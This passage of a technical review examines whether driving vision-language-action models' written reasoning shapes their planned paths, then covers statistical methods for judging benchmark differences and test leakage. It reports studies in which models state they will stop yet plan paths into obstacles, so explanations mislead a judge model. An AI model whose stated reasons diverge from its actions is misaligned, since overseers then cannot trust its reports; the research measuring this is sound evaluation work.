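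While the model was writing the plan, 27% of the attention in its final layer went to the ego-state priors, 19% to its own reasoning and less than 2% to the images. In the middle layers, the reasoning received more attention than the priors, 21% against 18%. Attention weights are weak evidence of cause, because they don't show how much the output would change if the text were different. The reasoning may also already contain information from the images.

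### Changing the reasons in newer models

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, edited a model's written reasoning, kept everything else the same and measured how far the planned path moved on average, rather than how its score changed. They subtracted the shift caused by a paraphrase, because even a harmless rewording can move a path. The table gives the results in metres for three models on NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV data. For the last row, they blanked the cameras instead of editing the reasoning.

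| Change | AutoVLA | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning deleted | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Decision rewritten by a language model | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Decision negated | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Decision from another scene | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| Cameras blanked | 2.58 | 3.24 | 3.28 |

Changing the content of Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning did change its planned path, but at most a fifth as much as blanking the cameras did. Deleting the reasoning moved the path hardly more than rewording it did. Wrong reasoning could therefore mislead the planner somewhat, but the planner produced much the same path with no reasoning at all. AutoVLA showed nearly the opposite pattern, since deleting its reasoning had a larger effect than any change to the content.

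The design of the Alpamayo models helps explain this. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), the part that produces the path has access to the written reasoning and also to the processed images, past motion and prompt. Information about a pedestrian can therefore influence the path without passing through the written reasoning.

The written reasoning did depend on the images. When Manalu and colleagues painted out an object that a model had named as important, the model's new reasoning no longer mentioned it. But the model's new path did not always match its new reasoning.

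Another test compared the direction each model stated with the direction of its planned path. AutoVLA's path ended on the stated side in 66 of 74 scenes, but Alpamayo-1.5's did in only 71 of 155, about the rate expected by chance. Alpamayo's result may overstate the mismatch, because its stated reasons include small moves such as nudging right within a lane, while the test checks only the side on which the path ends. On a road that bends left, a car that nudges right can still end up to the left of its original heading.

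### A stopped car in the lane

To see whether a planner reacts to what is ahead, a tester needs scenes in which keeping the same speed is wrong. In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested Alpamayo-1.5 in the CARLA simulator on pairs of scenes that were identical except that one had a stationary obstacle in the car's lane. Of the model's sampled plans, 58.1% passed through the space the obstacle occupied.

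A simple classifier could tell almost perfectly from the model's visual features whether an obstacle was there (AUROC 99.8%), so the model had not overlooked it. Yet at distances of 8 to 12 metres, the model's plans hit the obstacle in every scene, with many braking too late to avoid it.

The team then used AlpaSim, a simulator that runs reconstructions of recorded drives, to let the model plan repeatedly as it approached a hazard. In 24 scenes, a car ahead stopped, and the ego vehicle would hit it unless it braked. The ego vehicle slowed by about 2 metres per second compared with its normal drive, but still collided in 13 of the 24 scenes. When the other car kept driving in the same scenes, the ego vehicle never collided.

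Cercola and colleagues tested what the plan depended on by altering one kind of input at a time on 120 real clips. Removing the car's past motion changed the planned forward movement roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras did, and swapping the written reasoning changed it least. The exact ratio means little, because a prompt without past motion is as unnatural as a black image. The cameras had relatively more influence on steering.

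In another test, researchers turned a stopped vehicle sideways across the lane. The model recommended stopping in 99.0% of its explanations, up from 10.4%, but its planned travel distance changed by only 0.41 metres. A judge model given only those explanations would have scored this as a large improvement in safety.

The model could produce a safe path. When the team steered the planning process away from the stopped car, without changing the model's weights, the ego vehicle avoided it in all 24 scenes. The steering used the stopped car's exact position, which a real car would have to estimate.

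These results answer the main objection to Song and colleagues' test, because trusting the measured speed does not justify hitting a stopped car. However, they cover only one model in simulated emergencies. The team also tested 273 moments from real recordings in which a stationary object, usually a parked vehicle, was near the car's path. Only 2.5% of the plans would have touched the object, and no braking was necessary. Human drivers rarely head straight for a stopped car, so recorded drives contain few examples for training or testing this reaction.

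### Driving with and without stated reasons

The best evidence that stated reasoning helps comes from NVIDIA, which compared *Alpamayo-R1* with a version that outputs only a path and found that the reasoning model drove better. The two versions also differed in their training, so the gain could come from better learning rather than from the text the model writes while driving. NVIDIA also tested the reasoning model in a real car on city streets, where it took 99 milliseconds to go from input to plan.

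According to NVIDIA, reward-based training also made the model's actions 37% more consistent with its reasoning. Results from Manalu and colleagues partly fit this claim. They say that Alpamayo-1.5's released weights had such training and Alpamayo-R1's did not. Changing the decision moved Alpamayo-1.5's path more than Alpamayo-R1's, but Alpamayo-1.5 was no better at ending up on the side it had stated.

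KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (November 2026) provides evidence on the other side. It describes a driving policy without language that has 68 million parameters and scored higher in AlpaSim than Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5, the latter of which has about 10 billion. The policy receives two front-camera frames taken one second apart, the car's speed and, optionally, up to three points on the route ahead. It was trained on about 1,800 hours of public driving data, compared with 80,000 hours for Alpamayo 1, and training took less than a day on a machine with eight graphics processors.

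KE:SAI designed the training to prevent the shortcuts that Song and colleagues and Cercola and colleagues describe. In the first stage, the model learns to recognise its surroundings from the images, without knowing its speed. In the second, it learns to plan a path and receives the speed. Only in the third does it receive the route points, each of which the program leaves out 91% of the time. The chance that all three are missing is

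$$0.91^3 \approx 0.75,$$

so in three quarters of the examples, the model has to drive without them.

This policy can't answer questions about a road scene, so a high driving score in AlpaSim doesn't require good answers. Its score doesn't show that reasoning is useless to a model that has it, because the two systems differ in data, design and training as well as in language, and the small policy had trained on about seven hours of AlpaSim's own training scenes. NVIDIA's comparison is a better measure of the effect of reasoning because its two models have more in common.

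NVIDIA's newer Alpamayo 2 Edge, with 2 billion parameters, writes out its reasoning only when needed. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) reports that closed-loop reinforcement learning improved the model's driving by 48.9% over its best version before this training. That comparison doesn't show how much reasoning contributes. A more informative test would run the same model with reasoning always on, always off and on only when needed, and report results for difficult scenes separately.

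### A real car on a cone course

*DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, September 2026) tested general-purpose models by having them drive a real Toyota Corolla through a course marked with cones. The models controlled the steering, accelerator and brakes one command at a time, while a human supervisor was ready to brake. Each model had up to three attempts in one continuous chat, so it could learn from its mistakes. Progress is the share of the course a model covers before any collision while staying within 4 metres of the centre line.

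| Model | First attempt | Second attempt | Third attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49% | 100% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9% | 10% | 45% |
| Grok 4.6 | 8% | 11% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 6% |

GPT-6 Astra finished in 5 minutes and 22 seconds on its second attempt. This is a real driving achievement for a general model, and no question-answer test could have shown it. A driver who steers too late sees the next cones from a worse position and has to correct the mistake, but a wrong answer on a question-answer test doesn't affect the next question. Song and colleagues' shortcut would also help little here, because the model has no human driver's motion to continue.

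The course leaves out most of what makes driving on roads difficult. GPT-6 Astra covered 134.7 metres at an average of 1.5 km/h, well below walking pace. At that speed, a model can spend several seconds on each command, which would be too slow in normal traffic. The course also doesn't test how a model deals with other traffic, right of way or a child running into the road.

Each model had two or three attempts at a single course, and later attempts could build on earlier ones. On first attempts alone, GPT-6 Astra still leads, but it covered only half the course. The scores also don't show why the other models failed. Those models may have misjudged where the cones were, chosen the wrong direction or misunderstood how far the car would move after a command.

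Asking the model questions during the drive could help separate these causes. Before each command, a tester could ask where the next gap is, how far away it is and where the command will take the car, then compare the answers with the car's measured position. If models with more accurate answers also drove further, and correcting a wrong answer changed the next command, that would be direct evidence that good answers carry over to driving.

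## Judging whether a reported difference is real

One model can outscore another because it is better, the test questions suited it by chance, its training data included test material, or the two were tested under different conditions. A reader can check some of these explanations using only the published scores and the number of questions and scenes.

### What an interval covers

*Where Does the Answer Come From?* reports that Claude named the right camera for 82.62% of 122 questions, with a 95% confidence interval of 81.77% to 83.47%. If researchers repeated a study many times and calculated such an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. The interval's meaning therefore depends on what is repeated. In this study, Claude answered the same 122 questions five times, so the interval shows how much its score might change if someone ran those questions again,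 not how it would do on other questions of the same kind.

For that, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger set. If a model gets a share $\hat p$ of $n$ questions right, the 95% interval is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

For Claude, this gives

$$82.6\% \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.826 \times 0.174}{122}} = 82.6\% \pm 6.7 \text{ points},$$

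or about 76% to 89%.

The narrow interval supports the claim that Claude beats GPT-5.4 on these 122 questions, since GPT-5.4's interval over repeated runs is 76.98% to 78.10%. The broader claim that Claude is better at finding evidence in such scenes in general requires the wide interval. More runs would barely narrow that interval, because differences between runs account for only about 4% of the variance in a single run's score.

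Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, can make scores steadier, but Miller advises against it. In one of his examples, a lower temperature triples the part of the variance that extra runs cannot remove.

The formula also breaks down on small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with 100 questions and found that intervals meant to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. For the people who got 14 of 15 DriveBench questions right, the formula gives an impossible range of 81% to 106%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which is

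$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \quad z = 1.96.$$

It gives 70% to 99% for the 15 questions and 75% to 88% for Claude.

### Comparing two models on the same questions

Claude's lead over GPT-5.4 amounts to about six questions. Because both models answered the same questions, a tester can compare them using only the questions that one got right and the other got wrong. Suppose Claude alone was right on 12 questions and GPT-5.4 alone on 6. Two equally good models would split 18 disagreements at least that unevenly about 24% of the time. If Claude alone was right on 6 and GPT-5.4 alone on none, a split that uneven would happen only 3% of the time. The averages are the same in both cases, so a reader needs the result for each question to tell them apart.

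Without those results, a reader can still estimate the standard error of the difference from the standard errors of the two scores and the correlation $r$ between the models' results:

$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2r\,SE_A\,SE_B}$$

Two models' results on the same questions are usually positively correlated, because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for another. Claude leads GPT-5.4 by 5.1 points, but the margin of error is 7.1 points if the correlation is 0.5, so GPT-5.4 could be the better model. Claude's 21-point lead over InternVL3 is convincing even if the correlation is zero, which gives a margin of 10.9 points.

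When a paper leaves out the number of questions, readers can sometimes infer it from the scores. Every score on the in-house test of Chinese city driving in *Qwen-Drive-1.0* is a multiple of half a point, which suggests 200 questions. The rise from 59% to 71% would then have a margin of error of about 9 points without pairing the answers by question. The improvement is probably real, but could be as small as 3 points or as large as 21.

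### Questions that share a scene

These calculations assume that each question is independent of the others. Driving questions usually come in groups, and if glare hides the traffic in one scene, a model may fail most of the questions about it. The main test of DriveAnswer, from Nguyen and colleagues, has 2,830 questions on 38 scenes, or about 74 per scene. With $m$ questions per scene and a correlation $\rho$ between results from the same scene, $n$ questions are worth only

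$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Nguyen and colleagues do not report the correlation. If it is 0.05, which is an assumption, the effective number is

$$\frac{2{,}830}{1 + 73.5 \times 0.05} \approx 605.$$

The table shows how the assumption affects the margin around the best untrained model's accuracy of 67.31%.

| Assumed correlation | Effective number of questions | 95% margin |
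|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,830 | ±1.7 points |
| 0.01 | 1,631 | ±2.3 points |
| 0.05 | 605 | ±3.7 points |
| 0.10 | 339 | ±5.0 points |
| 0.20 | 180 | ±6.8 points |

A correlation of 0.05 is not especially pessimistic, since text benchmarks suggest higher values. Miller found that accounting for groups of related questions multiplied the standard error on three text benchmarks by 1.10, 1.88 and 3.05. Given the average group sizes, this implies correlations of roughly 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The correlation for driving questions may well be lower than these, because questions about different cars in a street probably have less in common than questions about one text passage or translations of one question.

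Some of the differences DriveAnswer reports are much larger than the corrected margin of error. Before training, Gemma-4-12B led Qwen3-VL-8B by 27 points on answering when the evidence was present and abstaining when it was not, and the margin of error is about 5 points at a correlation of 0.05. After full training, the two scored 82.44% and 82.08%, a difference of ten questions, which is too small to rank them.

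With question-level results, Miller's formula calculates the standard error directly from the groups, without assuming a correlation. *evalci* (2026) provides a Python library for this kind of analysis. However, 38 scenes are few, and Bowyer and colleagues found that Miller's correction also gives intervals that are too narrow when data are scarce.

The tester also has to choose the right groups. Gangisetty and colleagues derived 26,788 yes-or-no questions from 520 images, including 72 counterfactual versions with different weather. A counterfactual image belongs in the same group as its original, and frames from the same drive belong together.

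### How test material gets into training data

Leakage means that a model has trained on test material or closely related material. nuScenes has been public since 2019, and its images can enter training data on their own, with captions, or in a question set. *Reflect-VLA* (2026), for example, describes a driving model that trained on seven question sets, including LingoQA, DriveLM and nuScenes-QA. *Where Does the Answer Come From?* acknowledges that the models it tested may have encountered nuScenes images, metadata or captions.

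Most benchmark builders put all questions about a scene in either the training set or the test set. This keeps test scenes out of training within one benchmark, but other benchmarks divide the same recordings differently. DriveAnswer uses 802 of the 850 labelled nuScenes scenes, 739 of them for training. The official split has only 700 training scenes, so at least 39 of DriveAnswer's must come from the official validation set, which nuScenes-QA uses for testing. DriveBench takes its images from DriveLM's training set, so a model trained on all of DriveLM was also trained on DriveBench's images.

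Ordinary filters can miss overlap between training and test data. The filter in *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026) removes a training item only if both its image and its text closely match a test item, because datasets often reuse an image with new questions. A nuScenes frame from the test set would therefore stay in the training data if it were paired with a different question. The filter also can't remove anything the underlying language model memorised earlier.

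Separate scenes can also show the same street, as the nuScenes training and test scenes often do. When *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) divided the data by place to avoid this overlap, some map-drawing models lost more than 45 points of mean average precision. *Polymap* (2025) argues that the overlap doesn't affect object detection, because different objects appear on the same road at different times. By the same reasoning, the overlap should have little effect on questions about a pedestrian's movement, but a model might answer questions about lanes or signs by recalling the street from its training data.

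Even testing a model on new clips doesn't help if the questions follow a pattern it saw in training. Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Autonomous Driving Agent with Language-based Memory*, had GPT-5.6 Luna write six-option questions about driving clips. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model on one type of question, then tested it on other clips with both that type and a new, harder type. The table gives accuracy in percent.

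| Model | Type used in training | New type |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model, without memory of earlier frames | 98.1 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, with the full video | 94.3 | 90.4 |
| Random guessing | 16.7 | 16.7 |

GPT-5.6 Luna was instructed to write questions that require the whole clip, but the trained model received only the last few frames. The trained model's 98.1% score therefore probably comes mostly from patterns in the questions and options. The new question type is harder, which explains some of the drop, but GPT-5.6 Luna lost only 4 points on it while the trained model lost 40. GPT-5.6 Luna's own scores may be inflated because it wrote the questions. The results are good evidence of a shortcut in driving data, but not of leaked test items.

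Tests can check whether benchmark items leaked into a model's training data, but they need careful controls. *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025) proposes changing the meaning of test items, since a model that has memorised the originals should do worse on the changed versions. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) shows that such tests can mislead. On one benchmark, an older general model that was very unlikely to have seen the medical data produced the same warning signs as the medical models. The same kind of test on a driving benchmark would need a similar control, such as a model that predates the benchmark's recordings.

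New or private recordings are a better safeguard against models having trained on the test material. However, a public test is new only to models that finished training before its release, and outsiders can't check a private test such as the Qwen team's. For ScenePilot-4K, Wang and colleagues kept training and test videos separate and concluded that the test measures generalisation to unseen scenarios. That holds for the models they trained, but the videos come from YouTube and Bilibili, where developers of general models may have collected them too.

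### Same benchmark, different test

Two papers can use the same benchmark name for different measurements. According to *Rethinking Language's Role in Efficient VLA for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), DriveLM's final score combines multiple-choice accuracy, a judge model's marks, word-overlap measures and a score for matching objects, so a paper that reports only accuracy on DriveLM is reporting a different measurement. The size of a subset can also be unclear. Xie and colleagues give the number of questions used for DriveBench's main results as 1,261 in their overview but 1,461 in an appendix.

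Small subsets can make two papers appear to disagree. Suppose one paper reports that a model answered 55 of 60 questions correctly (91.7%), and another reports 47 of 50 (94.0%) for the same model on a different subset. The Wilson intervals are 82% to 96% and 84% to 98%, so chance alone could explain the gap.

Changing the judge can change a score for the same answers. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* reports scores of 77.8 and 79.4 for one model on LingoQA, using different judges. The 77.8 is 5.8 points above MiMo-Embodied's score from the same judge. But even this lead is uncertain, because if results for the five questions on each clip have a correlation of 0.05, the margin of error is 5.9 points when the two models aren't compared question by question.

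Image size can also affect a model's score. Nguyen and colleagues trained their models on images with a longest side of at most 384 pixels, whereas nuScenes images are 1,600 pixels wide. A pedestrian 40 pixels wide in the original shrinks to about 10. Testing the same model on full-size images may produce a different score.

An average can depend mostly on how unreadable replies are scored. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* reports a causal reasoning average of 15.25 for MiMo-Embodied and 58.30 for the team's own model. Three of the four results in MiMo-Embodied's average are zeros for replies in the wrong format. The fourth is 61%, as high as any competitor's score on that test. Following the required format is useful, but a reader could easily mistake the 43-point gap for a difference in reasoning.

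Developers also choose which scores to place side by side. *MiMo-Embodied* (2025) mixes results from its team's own evaluation framework, which it marks, with results from elsewhere. The Qwen team ran every model itself with the same settings and judge, which is fairer, but it also built two of the tests, including the causal-reasoning test on which its model had its largest lead. A developer naturally tests what it trained for, so a large lead on its own benchmark should be confirmed on someone else's. DriveAnswer has a milder version of this problem. Qwen3-VL-8B worded the questions and was also one of the models tested, but the reference answers came from separate records, and Gemma still did better than Qwen3-VL-8B.

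### What a report should disclose

*Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) reproduces a conference checklist on which researchers are expected to state which sources of variation their error bars capture. *CoVLM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for cars that also receive images from roadside cameras, includes the data splits, prompts, scoring programs, model details and individual predictions in its release, so outsiders can recalculate the results and compare models question by question.

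| What to disclose | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|
| Number of questions, clips and scenes | Calculate an interval that allows for groups |
| Whether an interval covers runs, questions or scenes | Check that it fits the claim |
| Each model's result on every question | Compare models on the same questions |
| Recordings and question sets used in training, with their splits | Look for leakage |
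| Dates of the recordings, the test's release and the end of training | Judge whether the test was new to the model |
| Exact model version, prompt, image size, cameras and frames | Repeat the test |
| Judge version and prompt, and the treatment of refusals and unreadable replies | Separate wrong answers from format problems |
| Which scores the team measured and which it copied | Avoid comparing different set-ups |
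| Who built the test and who can access it | Decide whether the result needs outside confirmation |
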